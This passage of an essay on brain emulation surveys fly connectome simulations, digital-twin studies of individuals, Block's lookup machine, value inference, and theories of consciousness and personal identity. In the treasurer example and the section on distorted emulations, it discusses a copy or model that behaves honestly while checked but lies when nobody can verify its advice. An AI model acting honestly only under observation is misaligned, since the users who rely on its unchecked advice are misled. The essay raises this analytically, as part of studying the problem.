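Later in 2026, two groups used maps that include the nerve cord. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, used a map of one female fly and kept Shiu and colleagues' settings. They tested 15 pathways with known effects on behaviour. Seven carried a signal, lost it when the researchers rewired the network, and met the criterion set in advance for the animal's behaviour. A pathway generally worked if it supplied at least 2% of its target's input. The command for an emergency take-off did not reach the jumping muscle's motor neuron, because in real flies it passes partly through gap junctions, which the map does not show. The command reached the neuron once the researchers added a connection by hand.

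The network was then put into NeuroMechFly, a simulated fly body. The simulated fly reached 95% of 32 odour sources, but only 18% after the network was rewired without changing each neuron's number of connections. This looked like strong evidence that the real wiring could guide the fly to food.

In *The cyborg fly*, Muñoz Arias (2026) rebuilt the experiment and found another explanation. Minnick and colleagues had written a rule that turned the fly according to the difference in odour between its left and right sides. The network mainly contributed a single number to this rule, the "valence", which set how strongly the odour attracted or repelled the fly. When Muñoz Arias switched the rule off, the fly did no better than a random walk. When he fixed the valence at +1, damaged networks did as well as the intact one.

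| Network | Sources reached (of 32), valence from the network | Sources reached, valence fixed at +1 |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 22.8 | 23.5 |
| Shuffled | 6.2 | 22.9 |
| Odour-learning centre disabled | 2.7 | 24.8 |

His rebuilt fly reached fewer sources than the original, so it was not an exact copy, but the pattern is clear. Minnick and colleagues had noted that their tests did not show that the wiring computes the turn. The real wiring supplied a suitable valence.

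Muñoz Arias also simulated a male fly's nervous system from a newly published map of 166,700 neurons and 124 million synapses. In both the male and female simulations, sugar on the mouthparts made the proboscis extend, and a leg resisted when pushed. This reflex survived in 39 of 40 tests where he replaced the simulated muscles with motors or other devices. But neither simulated fly could stand, walk on six legs or stay upright in the air without controllers he added.

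### How far a wiring diagram fixes activity

Some of these failures may have little to do with the accuracy of the maps. Imagine one neuron that excites itself. Its activity *x* changes at each step by the rule *x*(*t*+1) = *g* × *w* × *x*(*t*), where *w* is the strength of the connection and *g* is how strongly the neuron responds to input. Suppose a perfect scan shows that *w* is 1 but does not measure *g*. With the same wiring, activity falls to about 0.5% of its starting level after 50 steps if *g* is 0.9, but grows 117-fold if *g* is 1.1.

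Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, studied this problem in large networks with many loops. One network, the "teacher", stood for a real brain. A second, the "student", had the same connections, but the properties of its individual neurons were unknown. The researchers trained the student to reproduce the teacher's activity. Sharing the teacher's wiring often did little to make the student's activity match, but with recordings from a small subset of the teacher's neurons, the student could also predict the activity of the unrecorded ones. This is a further reason to record a person's brain activity before the scan, and the researchers' theory can help experimenters choose which neurons to record.

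The fly models show the same ambiguity. When Muñoz Arias simulated spiking neurons, at most 5% of 4,320 runs produced a rhythm in the leg circuits. When he kept the wiring but modeled average firing rates, with a smooth command from the brain, an average of 5.25 of the male fly's six leg circuits produced a rhythm.

Minnick and colleagues found another case in the Kenyon cells, which help flies learn about odours. Normally 5 to 10% of them respond to an odour, but 68% did in the model, and most kept firing after the odour was gone. This was partly due to a systematic error in the software that predicts each neuron's transmitter, which had labelled two large inhibitory cells as excitatory. These cells have 22,926 synapses onto the Kenyon cells. Even after correcting this, the researchers got realistic activity only when they weakened a different class of synapse to 15% of its assumed strength.

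Wiring predicts behavior best where signals pass through few steps. In flies, taste neurons on the mouthparts reach the proboscis motor neuron in two steps, and that pathway worked in every map. Taste neurons on the legs need three or four steps. Sugar on the feet makes real flies extend the proboscis, but it never did so in the simulated flies. Nobody knows which pathways produce honesty in a human brain, but they probably have more than two steps, so wiring may predict it less well.

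### From reflexes to an individual's memories and values

None of these tests measured whether a model had kept anything that a particular animal had learned. The Eon fly's synapses never change, and Andregg acknowledged that it cannot form long-term memories. Such a model might still contain what the original animal learned before the scan, if the map captured it, but it could hold new information only while ongoing activity sustained that information. A human upload with this limitation would have severe amnesia and could not spend thirty years on a research problem.

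Minnick and colleagues added one kind of learning to their simulated fly. While the fly searched for food, a simulated dopamine signal weakened synapses between the Kenyon cells and the neurons that drive approach. All 20 flies reached the odour before training, and none did afterwards. In the original network, however, the flies learned to avoid the odour even if it was absent during training, because so many Kenyon cells fired without it. The learning became specific to the odour only after the researchers weakened the overactive synapses.

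This shows that a model can acquire a new memory, which is easier than preserving an old one. A fly's memories of odours depend on the strengths of its Kenyon cells' output synapses. The map of the female's nervous system shows about 37 outgoing connections per Kenyon cell, compared with about 200 in an earlier map of another brain, so the newer map probably misses most of these connections. The models also infer each connection's strength from its number of synapses, so if learning had halved a synapse's strength without removing it, they would not reflect the change.

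A convincing test would be to teach one fly to avoid an odour, leave its sibling untrained, scan both, and see whether only the trained fly's emulation avoids the odour. None of the groups discussed here has done this. They would also need maps accurate enough to tell two flies apart. The male and female models do behave differently. For example, only the male model signals a take-off when an object looms towards it. But Muñoz Arias warns that with one animal of each sex, nobody can separate sex differences from individual differences or mapping errors. Some of the female model's failures arise because much of its left visual system is unlabelled. Even in worms, which are unusually alike, 40 to 50% of synaptic connections can differ between individuals.

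These models are even further from reproducing values. The closest they come is the valence in Minnick and colleagues' fly, and the team had to choose how to calculate it. When they subtracted the activity of neurons that drive avoidance from that of neurons that drive approach, all 20 trained flies avoided the odour. When they added the activity of all these neurons instead, the same kind of training had no visible effect, and all 20 flies still went to the odour.

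## Can a model act like a person without sharing the person's values?

Language models already answer questions as particular people without a brain scan, whereas no simulated fly has inherited anything like a value from a particular animal. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a simple case, a diary model that would probably invent a childhood memory that the diary omits. They expect such a model to do well on material like the diary but fail in unfamiliar situations, because it has not captured what caused the diarist to write those entries.

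An invented value is harder to catch than the invented memory, which the author's sister could compare with her own. If the diary never mentions a serious temptation, the model will still answer when asked whether the author would take a bribe, and the answer will sound like her. Nobody has a record to check it against, and the author herself may not know whether she would take the bribe.

### The same behaviour from different causes

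In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argued against the view that a machine is intelligent if it can reply sensibly to whatever anyone types. He imagined a machine that does this just by looking up its replies. Programmers list every conversation that people could type in an hour and keep those in which one party always replies sensibly. To make the replies consistent, they might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the remaining conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. After the judge's second sentence, it looks for conversations that begin with all three lines, and so on.

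Block's machine could pass for Aunt Bertha for an hour, but he says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, a programmer thought of the pun. Its kind replies likewise don't show that it values kindness, because a programmer wrote down what a kind woman would say.

Nobody could build this machine. Block discusses a rough estimate that assumes 10¹⁵ meaningful 20-word sentences and 100 sentences in an hour. That makes (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. He answers that the machine only has to be logically possible, since he is attacking a definition. The size matters to engineers, though, because a program that fits in a real computer can't store every reply and has to work replies out by some shorter method. One such method includes Aunt Bertha's own values, while another includes a general idea of what elderly aunts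 tend to say. For an hour, the two might give much the same results.

Block imagined Martians who behave as people do but whose minds work differently, and said it would be chauvinism to deny that they were intelligent. So a difference in mechanism does not by itself prove that a model lacks a person's values. Block was more doubtful that a machine could think if it mimicked someone by calculating the path of every particle in their body or, in a variant he suggested, by simulating their neurons. But whether such a machine thinks is a separate question from whether it would act on the person's values.

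### One record, two sets of values

Suppose a treasurer sometimes finds that a lie would benefit her. If she has integrity, she loses 50 units of self-respect whenever she lies (the figures here are invented). If she only fears exposure, she loses nothing by lying but loses 100 units if she is found out, so her expected loss is 100 multiplied by the chance of exposure. Either way, she lies only if the benefit is greater than the expected loss.

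| Situation | Benefit of lying | Chance of exposure | Cost if she has integrity | Cost if she fears exposure | Does she lie? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual accounts | 10 | 90% | 50 | 90 | No |
| Expenses claim | 30 | 50% | 50 | 50 | No |
| Report to the board | 45 | 60% | 50 | 60 | No |
| Advice that nobody can check | 20 | 2% | 50 | 2 | Only if she merely fears exposure |

A model trained on a treasurer's accounts, expenses and board reports could learn to value honesty or only to avoid being caught lying. A thousand more decisions of the same kinds would not show which it had learned, because both sets of values predict them all correctly. Someone who was 90% sure beforehand that the model had learned integrity should still be 90% sure afterwards. The two sets of values would lead to different behavior when nobody can check the treasurer's advice, but undetected lies leave few records,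 and either kind of treasurer would tell an interviewer that honesty matters to her. Users who relied on an upload for advice they could not check would be putting it in this untested situation.

Even a complete record of behaviour would not settle what someone values. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide a person into a reward function *R*, which scores what she wants, and a planner *p*, which turns her wants into actions and contains all her biases and mistakes. Together they produce her policy π, which specifies what she would do in every situation:

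*p*(*R*) = π

Suppose an observer knows the person's behaviour π perfectly. Whatever values *R* the observer proposes, some planner will fit them to π, even if it is only one that ignores *R* and always produces π. The behaviour therefore doesn't rule out any set of values.

Scientists often deal with rival explanations by choosing the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation, and argue that three absurd explanations are among the simplest:

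- She wants nothing, and her planner produces these actions anyway.
- She wants to do exactly what she does at every moment, and never makes a mistake.
- She wants the reverse of everything she does, and always picks the worst option.

Each takes little more than a description of her behaviour, while a realistic account of her goals and biases takes a longer program. Any realistic account also has a counterpart with the opposite values. Let −*p* be the planner that treats every reward as if it had the opposite sign. Then

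(−*p*)(−*R*) = *p*(*R*) = π

The two reversals cancel out and add almost nothing to the program's length. Armstrong and Mindermann claim the result only for reasonable programming languages, because someone could invent a language in which the true account is the shortest. They admit that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable.

They propose adding "normative assumptions" about what counts as a mistake, which observation alone can't supply. They note that people often agree about when someone is being irrational, so people must already share many of these assumptions. This is presumably why friends can understand each other's values fairly well. A friend's judgment of a faulty upload is less reassuring, because the friend's assumptions come from dealing with ordinary human brains.

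Copying is still possible despite this result. A copy with exactly the original's policy would do whatever she would have done, and nobody would need to separate her values from her mistakes. Someone who wanted to improve the copy would need to separate them. Suppose the original always sleeps on a decision that could hurt people. Engineers might remove this habit as an inefficiency, when it was how she made sure she acted on her conscience. An AI that tried to pursue her values directly would face the same problem. For any policy the AI might follow, there is some reward function under which that policy would lose at least half as much as the worst possible policy.

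### How well records predict a person

In practice, a records-based model draws on far less information than a complete policy contains. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,052 Americans, and an AI interviewer spent about two hours asking each about their life story and views on social issues. To simulate a participant, the researchers gave a language model the whole transcript, about 6,500 words on average, and told it to imitate that person.

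The participants and their simulations then answered the same 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and behaviour. They also completed a personality questionnaire, five economic games and five experiments. The participants did all of this again two weeks later, because people do not always give the same answer twice, and a model can't fairly be blamed for missing an answer that the person would soon change. Park and colleagues allowed for this with a measure called normalised accuracy:

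normalised accuracy = share of the person's answers that the model matches ÷ share that the person repeats two weeks later

In Park and colleagues' study, models matched an average of 68.85% of people's answers, and people repeated an average of 81.25% of their own answers when asked again. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the models a score of 0.85.

Random guessing would have scored about 0.33, and simulations that knew only a participant's age, gender, race and political ideology scored 0.71. The interviews closed about half the gap between those simulations and the participants' own consistency. A score of 0.85 therefore doesn't mean that the simulations captured 85% of each person.

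A perfect score would not prove that a model was faithful either. Suppose a woman repeats 80 of her 100 answers and changes the other 20 because she has no firm view on those questions. A model that also matches 80 of her original answers scores 1, even if its 20 mistakes all concern convictions she would never give up. The score can even go above 1 if the model is more consistent than she is, which hardly makes it more like her. If she gives her usual answer to a yes-or-no question 90% of the time, independently on each occasion, her answers on two occasions will agree 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time. A model that always gives her usual answer will match her 90% of the time and score 0.90/0.82, or about 1.10.

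Park and colleagues later examined where the correct answers came from. In their interviews, participants directly stated the answers to about one survey question in ten and gave some basis for inferring the answers to about another four in ten. For the other half, the language model had to rely mostly on its general knowledge of people, as the diary model would for the missing memory.

### Digital twins that resemble the language model

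Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, tried a wider range of new questions. They used people's earlier answers to more than 500 questions about their personality, abilities, economic preferences and background. They gave each person's answers to a language model to create a "digital twin", the usual name for a records-based model of an individual. They then ran 19 new studies on 1,784 people and their twins, measuring 164 outcomes such as willingness to share an article or apply for a job.

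To measure accuracy, Peng and colleagues divided the difference between the person's answer and the twin's by the length of the scale, then subtracted the result from 1. If a person chose 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin chose 6, the accuracy was 1 − 1/6 = 0.83. They also calculated a correlation for each outcome, which shows whether people who gave higher answers than other people had twins that gave higher answers than other twins.

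| What produced the answers | Average accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Language model with no personal information | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Language model with 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Digital twin with more than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The twins showed no statistically significant gain in accuracy over models given only demographic facts. Most of their advantage over random choice came from the language model, which scored 0.734 with no information about the person. The twins were better at telling people apart, but a correlation of about 0.2 explains only about 4% of the variation between people.

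Accuracy and correlation measure different things, so a model can do well on one and poorly on the other. Peng and colleagues describe two similar people who rate their sense of lacking control as 2 and 4 out of 7. A demographic model might predict 3 for both, while their digital twins might predict 3 and 5. Every prediction is off by one point, but only the twins' predictions show which person feels less in control.

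Park and colleagues had reported much higher correlations. Peng and colleagues point out that Park's team calculated these across questions for each participant, instead of across participants for each question. Because some opinions are much more popular than others, a model that gave everyone the average American's answers could do well on the first measure without distinguishing one American from another.

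On a scale from 0 to 1, the twins' answers differed by an average of 0.252 from those of the people they represented, but by only 0.175 from those of the underlying language model with no personal information. This shift towards the model's answers is partly a systematic error. The twins trusted other people more than the real participants did, were more willing to pay taxes to improve everyone's healthcare, and accepted hiring by algorithm more readily. They were also less accurate on questions where one answer was clearly more socially acceptable, and tended to choose that answer. A selfish person's twin might therefore seem more generous than the person, and averaging the answers of many twins would not remove the error.

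Some of the twins' humanlike behaviour may also have come from published psychology. People tend to stick with a preselected option, a tendency psychologists call the default effect. The twins showed it strongly in a classic experiment but not in a newly designed one. Peng and colleagues think the language model had probably learned the classic result from its training data. If so, the twins were repeating what somebody had already written down, as Block's machine does.

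Other language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did not solve the problem. The best version overall, GPT-4.1 with its random variation turned off, had an average correlation of only 0.232. The choice of model can still make a considerable difference on a single task. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026), the accuracy of twins in a pricing study ranged from 0.55 to 0.69, depending on the language model used.

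### What people say and what they do with money

Park and colleagues have since revised their study, using the newer model Claude Opus 5.5 and adding survey answers to the interviews. They confirmed Peng and colleagues' finding for simulations given only demographic facts. In a sample of 200 participants, the answers from these simulations matched those from a simulation with no personal information 75% of the time, but matched the actual person's only 61% of the time. When simulations were given both interviews and survey answers, they matched the simulation with no personal information 64% of the time and the person 73% of the time. So a strong model with detailed records can reproduce some of what distinguishes a person, at least in survey answers.

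The economic games, in which participants' choices affected how much money they and others received, gave a different result. In the Dictator Game, for example, one player decides how much of a sum to share with someone who has no say. Park and colleagues converted all choices to a scale from 0 to 1 and measured how far the predictions were from the actual choices.

| Basis of the prediction | Survey answers matched | Average error in the games |
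|---|---|---|
| Demographic facts | 61% | 0.27 |
| Interview and survey answers | 73% | 0.29 |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 80% | 0.21 |

Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28. The extra information about each person did not improve predictions in the games, although it clearly helped with the survey.

Park and colleagues attribute this partly to the simulations' tendency to choose whatever earned the most money. When they trained a smaller model on the participants' own responses, it tended to give too much instead. They suggest that interviews may show what people say they value without showing how they behave when money or reputation is at stake. The treasurer's interviewer would have the same difficulty. But how much someone gives away in a short game is only weak evidence of their character, so these results don't show that the simulations would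 also fail to predict the person's most important moral decisions.

### Brain scans that preserve ability but not values

The makers of an upload would copy the causes of behaviour directly, rather than guess them from records as the makers of a records-based model must. But they might copy some causes much better than others. In *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, Katja Grace (2014) summarises Bostrom's account of the possible results. A high-fidelity emulation would be much like the original person, a generic one would be humanlike without being a copy of anyone in particular, and a distorted one could do some human tasks but would be alien in other ways.

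A generic emulation would roughly match the species-generic level on Sandberg and Bostrom's ladder. It would presumably have to learn many of its values, as a child does, so scanning an honest person would not guarantee an honest emulation. A distorted emulation could be more dangerous because it might keep the original's skills. Yudkowsky's upload that becomes a psychopath is an example. Bostrom thought in 2014 that a distorted emulation would probably be possible before a high-fidelity one, and that research on emulation would probably lead to brain-inspired AI before either.

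The way engineers correct faults could also favour distorted emulations. It is much easier to test whether an upload can do algebra or remember a friend's name than whether it would keep a promise when nobody was watching. Engineers who kept making repairs until the upload performed well would therefore leave many of the faults that affected only its character. The citalopram experiment suggests that character can shift without any obvious malfunction.

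Engineers might also use machine learning to fill gaps in a scan, adjusting the unknown parts until the whole program performed its task. Lappalainen and colleagues did this in their model of a fly's visual system. Such an upload would be partly a records-based model, with the same weakness. Many different settings could produce the behaviour it was trained on, but only some would produce the original's choices in a new situation.

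### Whether emulation research does more harm than good

Some people who fear that AI will cause human extinction argue that research on brain emulation is harmful, even though they think a finished emulation might act much as a human being would and help humanity survive. They expect scientists to understand many parts of the brain, including some of its methods of learning, long before they can copy a whole person. AI developers could then scale up those methods to train powerful systems with human abilities but no human conscience. On this view, solving anything from 5% to 95% of the problem would be bad for the world, and a project is much more likely to end up in that range than to finish.

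The work would be hard to keep secret, since a project of this size would need many people for many years, and any of them could take what they had learned elsewhere. It would also be hard to copy a brain without understanding it. Researchers would probably have to test models of single neurons and small circuits along the way, and AI developers might use those models.

One reply is that some brain research would help safety more than it would help AI developers. Neuroscientists have already published tens of thousands of papers on the mouse cortex, where much of the learning takes place, so a complete wiring map might do little to make AI more capable. They know much less about the many small groups of neurons that produce basic drives, such as the need for company. A map could help them find the circuits behind compassion, which AI researchers might then try to imitate. This supports mapping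 brains but not necessarily emulating them, and even supporters of this reply tend to agree that trying to produce complete human emulations would be risky.

Others would work up from flies to mice and monkeys, checking each emulation against living animals before moving on. They doubt that an emulated mouse could threaten anybody. Their critics answer that another group could take the mouse's simulated cortex, make it thousands of times larger and train it for different purposes. Nobody has done anything like this, so neither side has a result that would settle the matter.

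Brain research may also make little difference because AI companies are already progressing so quickly without it. Even people who consider emulation research harmful accept that AI has borrowed little from neuroscience so far, which they attribute to how little neuroscientists yet understand. This reply is strong while AI development continues at its present speed, but it would be weaker if governments banned that development, because brain research might then give developers a way around the ban.

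The disagreement also depends on what kind of faults an incomplete emulation would have. If they were random errors in the timing of neurons' spikes, they might largely cancel out, and for days or weeks the emulation might make decisions that the original would endorse. But if engineers had left out whole processes, the errors would be systematic. An emulation that could not form new concepts, or felt no dread at things that should frighten it, might seem normal for half a minute and then become less like the original the longer it ran.

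## Would a faithful simulation be conscious, and would it be the same person?

An upload could satisfy its users, its colleagues and the original's family without being conscious, or it could be conscious and still be a different person from the original. Sandberg and Bostrom did not examine consciousness or personal identity. People who only want an upload's advice may not care about either, but both matter a great deal to anyone who hopes to live on as an upload. Consciousness also matters to engineers, because running a conscious upload as a test could harm it.

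### Replacing a brain one part at a time

The philosopher David Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, imagines tiny machines that replace a person's neurons one at a time. Each machine learns to imitate its neuron and then takes over from it, until no biological neurons are left. He argues as follows:

1. Each new part does exactly what the old part did, so the rest of the brain carries on as before. The person behaves normally throughout and, if asked, says that she is conscious.
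2. By the end, her consciousness has vanished suddenly, faded gradually or remained.
3. Suppose it vanishes when the machines replace one particular part. They could instead replace that part in ten smaller pieces. Either consciousness fades across the ten or it vanishes with one of them, which the machines can divide again. In the end, either it fades or a single neuron, or something smaller, makes the difference between a full conscious life and none. Chalmers thinks the second is extremely unlikely.
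4. Suppose it fades. At some stage she might see only in black and white, yet she would go on describing colours and would apparently believe that nothing had changed. Chalmers finds it implausible that a conscious person could be so wrong about her own experience.
5. So her consciousness probably remains, and the finished upload is conscious.

He thinks a similar argument shows that the upload's experiences would be the same kind as the original's. On his view, systems with the same pattern of causes have the same experiences, whatever they are made of. He puts consciousness in the same class as computing, in that a simulated computer really is a computer, even though a simulated rainstorm isn't wet.

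Chalmers's argument assumes more detail than any real upload is likely to have. Every replacement must reproduce its neuron's inputs and outputs perfectly. Anything smaller than a neuron, or outside the neurons, that affects how the brain works must be reproduced perfectly too. Chalmers also assumes that a computer can calculate all this behaviour. If the parts are slightly wrong, the person may start to behave differently. Someone whose colour vision was fading might then say so, which would make step 4 much weaker. Consciousness might well survive small errors, but this argument can't show that it would.

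Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, offer a version for imperfect copies. Let *d*ₖ be the distance between two systems' internal causal organisation, and *d*_Q the difference between their experiences. They assume that, for some constant *L*,

*d*_Q ≤ *L* × *d*ₖ

Suppose that 1 is the greatest possible difference in experience and that the upload's organisation is off by 0.001. If *L* is 2, the upload's experience differs from the original's by at most 0.002. If *L* is 5,000, the limit is 5, which rules nothing out. Nobody knows what *L* is for a brain or has a scale for measuring differences in experience. Kanai and Ma work out what follows if consciousness depends on causal organisation, but they don't claim to have proved that it does.

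Their comparison covers a system's inner workings as well as its replies. Block's machine, which looks up everything it says, would therefore fail even if it imitated Aunt Bertha perfectly. A model built from a person's records could fail for the same reason, even if it pleased the family. Chalmers thinks a superintelligent AI might one day use brain images, videos and writings to rebuild something close to a functional copy of a person. Today's digital twins are far from that, and often get even a person's survey answers wrong.

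### Why the right function might not be enough

According to integrated information theory, consciousness depends on how a system's physical parts affect one another. The theory's measure, Φ (phi), is above zero only if the system as a whole generates more information than its parts do separately. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015), a critique of the theory, discusses two small systems that perform the same function. One has a Φ above zero. The other has more components, but signals travel only forwards through it, and its Φ is zero.

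Tononi and Koch (2014) conclude in *Consciousness* that a computer running a faithful simulation of a human brain would "experience next to nothing". *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (Findlay, Marshall and colleagues, 2024) studies a small case in which an ordinary computer simulates a simple system. The computer reproduces everything the system does but has a quite different causal structure.

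If this theory is right, a better scan or finer equations wouldn't make an upload conscious, because the computer's hardware stays the same whatever program it runs. Different hardware might. According to *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), a silicon brain would be conscious in the same sense as we are if its physical parts affected one another much as neurons do. Chalmers treats two procedures alike: replacing each neuron with a chip inside the head, and having a computer elsewhere do the neuron's work and communicate by radio. The patient would behave identically in both cases, but integrated information theory implies that only the chips inside her head could preserve her consciousness.

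Kanai and Ma object that the theory's supporters choose the units to analyse by looking at the computer from outside. The computer's natural units might be combinations of hardware elements, which could have the brain's organisation even if single transistors do not. The theory also says that a system can be conscious at only one level of detail, which Kanai and Ma do not assume. The small examples can't settle this, since they only show what the theory implies. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) proposes judging rival theories by how well they explain the experience of healthy adults, since nobody doubts that they are conscious.

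A different objection is that consciousness depends on being alive. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth points out that neurons constantly maintain and rebuild themselves as well as process signals, and that some of their spikes may prevent a build-up of damaging chemicals. It may therefore be impossible to separate what a neuron computes from how it stays alive. The brain also uses nitric oxide as a signal, and because the gas passes freely through cell membranes, artificial neurons would have to detect it at an unworkable number of places.

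These facts make it doubtful that anyone could carry out Chalmers's procedure, but some of them are weaker objections to a complete upload, because an emulation could include simulated nitric oxide and metabolism, given enough data and computing power. Seth's deeper point is that this would still be a simulation. Nothing gets wet inside a computer that forecasts rain, and if experience depends on real metabolism, a simulation of metabolism won't produce it, however detailed it is.

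Seth also repeats Block's objection that the replacement argument is circular. If consciousness depends on biological material, it would change as the material was replaced, and the patient might not notice, because people can undergo a change in experience without experiencing it as a change. This weakens step 4, though it is much easier to believe that a patient could miss a small change than the loss of all colour.

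Many specialists agree with Chalmers that conscious computer systems are possible in principle. In *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of expert forecasts, the median estimate of that probability was 90%, and respondents cited brain emulation among their reasons. Someone could accept this and still think that a particular upload, on a particular machine, would feel nothing.

### Mandelbaum's dilemma

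In *Everything and More*, the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum (2022) argues that copying a brain's wiring diagram, or connectome, would not copy the mind, because the diagram leaves out serotonin, dopamine and other neuromodulators, which can silence a whole circuit or change its rhythm. Drugs can make people sleepy, calm or excited, probably without altering the wiring.

He thinks this leaves two options. Consciousness may require our particular biology, in which case a software copy would not be conscious. Or the mind may consist of functions, some of which operate below the level of whole neurons. Emulation would then still be possible in principle, but it would need far more data than its supporters hope, and it might never be practical if it had to include every molecule.

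Mandelbaum's argument is strong against anyone who thinks simulating the brain's wiring is enough. It is weaker against Sandberg and Bostrom, because participants at their workshop mostly favoured levels of detail that can include neuromodulators, and he does not show that an emulation at those levels would fail.

He also doubts that an upload without feelings would be useful. Wanting something seems to involve feeling a certain way, so an upload that felt nothing might want nothing and never start work. If beliefs require desires, it might not have beliefs either, and would then be a giant calculator that nobody knew how to control. This could happen to an upload without working neuromodulators, but its users would soon notice, tests could detect the problem, and a more detailed simulation could fix it. An upload that reproduced all the causes of the original's behaviour would work as she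 did, whether or not it felt anything. If the biological theory is true, tests could not reveal that upload's lack of feeling, and more detail could not fix it.

Writing about immortality, Mandelbaum points out that many people think of themselves as calm, patient or energetic. A copy of the brain's wiring alone might lose these traits. The rest of the body may matter too, since hormones affect mood and aggression. Zanichelli and colleagues report the common reply that lasting identity depends on memories and personality stored in the brain, while hormones mostly produce passing states. People who lose limbs or receive new organs remain themselves, so a simulated body may only need to work well enough for the brain to adapt to it.

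### Whether a conscious copy would be the original

Even a perfect, conscious upload might not be the person it copies. Chalmers imagines a twin who matches him molecule for molecule and has the same kind of experiences. If someone killed Chalmers and spared the twin, Chalmers would still be dead. Having the same organisation therefore can't be enough to make someone the same person, although Chalmers thinks it is enough for the same kind of consciousness.

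He describes three main theories of what a person needs in order to survive:

- Biological theories require the survival of the brain or the living organism.
- Psychological theories require the right sort of continuity between earlier and later mental states, including memories.
- Closest-continuer theories say that a person survives as whichever later being is most closely related to her, provided that it meets certain conditions.

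A scan that leaves the original alive is a problem for the psychological theory. The living woman and the upload both remember her childhood, but they are now two people, so they can't both be identical to the woman who was scanned. Chalmers compares this with an imagined operation that puts each half of a brain into a different body. The philosopher Derek Parfit held that in such a case the original person is identical to neither successor, but has a relation to both that contains what matters in survival. Chalmers suggests one could take the same view of a living original and her upload.

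Parfit's approach also allows survival to be partial or indefinite. *Realism about the external world* (2026) describes his example of a machine that destroys a traveller's body and rebuilds it elsewhere from a blueprint. If the machine recreates only some of the cells and the result is very similar to the original but not identical, has the traveller survived? Someone who believes in a separate, indivisible self seems to need a yes or no answer. Parfit could say that the question has no definite answer, even when we know everything about the cells and the resulting mind.

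Chalmers imagines a man called Dave, whose brain doctors replace at a rate of 1% a month. Replacing 1% does not seem to end anybody's life, so Dave should still exist after 100 months. Someone who thinks survival comes in degrees could answer that Dave survives each month almost completely but survives the whole process much less. If each step preserved 99% of what mattered and the losses compounded, about 37% would be left. Chalmers replies that the matter in our brains also changes over the years, and few people think this is slowly killing them. His reply depends on the replacements being perfect. If each new part made Dave slightly less honest, it would be easier to believe that the losses built up over 100 months.

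Chalmers leans towards thinking that people could survive an upload that destroys the brain, but is unsure enough that he would hesitate to try it. In a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers that he cites, 38% accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives teletransportation, and 31% that the person dies. Among those who favoured a psychological theory of personal identity, 67% chose survival, compared with 12% of those who favoured a biological theory.

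*Replication Ethics* (Kent, 2019) suggests that science might one day change these opinions. Before anyone knew about DNA, people could reasonably have thought that being a child's father meant only filling the role. Genetics then revealed a further fact that many people care about. A future theory of consciousness might likewise reveal a further fact about identity, which might count against uploads that seem functionally perfect.

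### A copy with 95% of the memories and different values

Suppose a treasurer who has always hated lying dies, and engineers make an upload from her brain. The upload keeps 95% of her memories but lies whenever lying benefits it.

| View | Perfect upload, original dead | Flawed upload, original dead | Flawed upload, original alive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | She is dead | She is dead | She is the living woman |
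| Psychological | She survives | Depends on how much values count | Disputed, because both continue her mental life |
| Closest continuer | She survives | She survives if the upload is close enough and has no better rival | She is the living woman |
| Survival by degrees | She has all that matters | She survives in part | She survives fully in the woman and partly in the upload |

Fidelity makes no difference to the biological verdict. A better scan might produce a kinder upload, but the treasurer would be just as dead.

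Under a psychological theory, the lost memories are probably a minor problem, since people forget a great deal and survive. The new values are harder to judge. People's values can also change greatly over thirty years, but usually through their own experiences and decisions. The upload's values changed because of a copying fault, which may not be the right sort of connection between her old mental states and the new ones.

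Under the closest-continuer theory, whether the upload is her depends on how it compares with its rivals. If engineers later made a second upload from the same scan, with 99% of her memories and her old values, it would have the better claim to be her. The first upload would no longer count as her, although nothing inside it had changed. Chalmers notes that some people find it unacceptable for anyone's survival to depend on outside facts like this.

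If survival comes in degrees, we need a way to combine different losses. Suppose the upload kept 95% of her memories and 30% of her values (the 30% is an invented figure). If memories make up 80% of what matters and values 20%, she survives to the degree 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.82. With the weights reversed, the result is 0.43. A brain scan can't determine the weights, so someone has to judge what matters, just as they do when deciding whether a simulation is adequate.

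### Whether people identify a person with her morals

In *The essential moral self*, Strohminger and Nichols (2014) found across five experiments that people consider moral traits more essential to identity than any other part of the mind. Memory was also fairly important, especially memory for emotional events and one's own life. Perception mattered about as little as purely physical traits. According to Heiphetz, Strohminger and Young (2015), participants imagined changes in another person's traits, such as empathy, and reported how much each would change who that person was.

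Strohminger and Nichols later found a similar pattern in people whose minds had actually changed, as reported in the Association for Psychological Science's *How Others See Our Identity Depends on Moral Traits, Not Memory*. Damage to moral faculties could make someone seem unrecognisable, while most other changes, including depression and the loss of higher-level thinking, did not. By this standard, the treasurer's family might reject her upload if its moral character had changed, even if its memories were intact.

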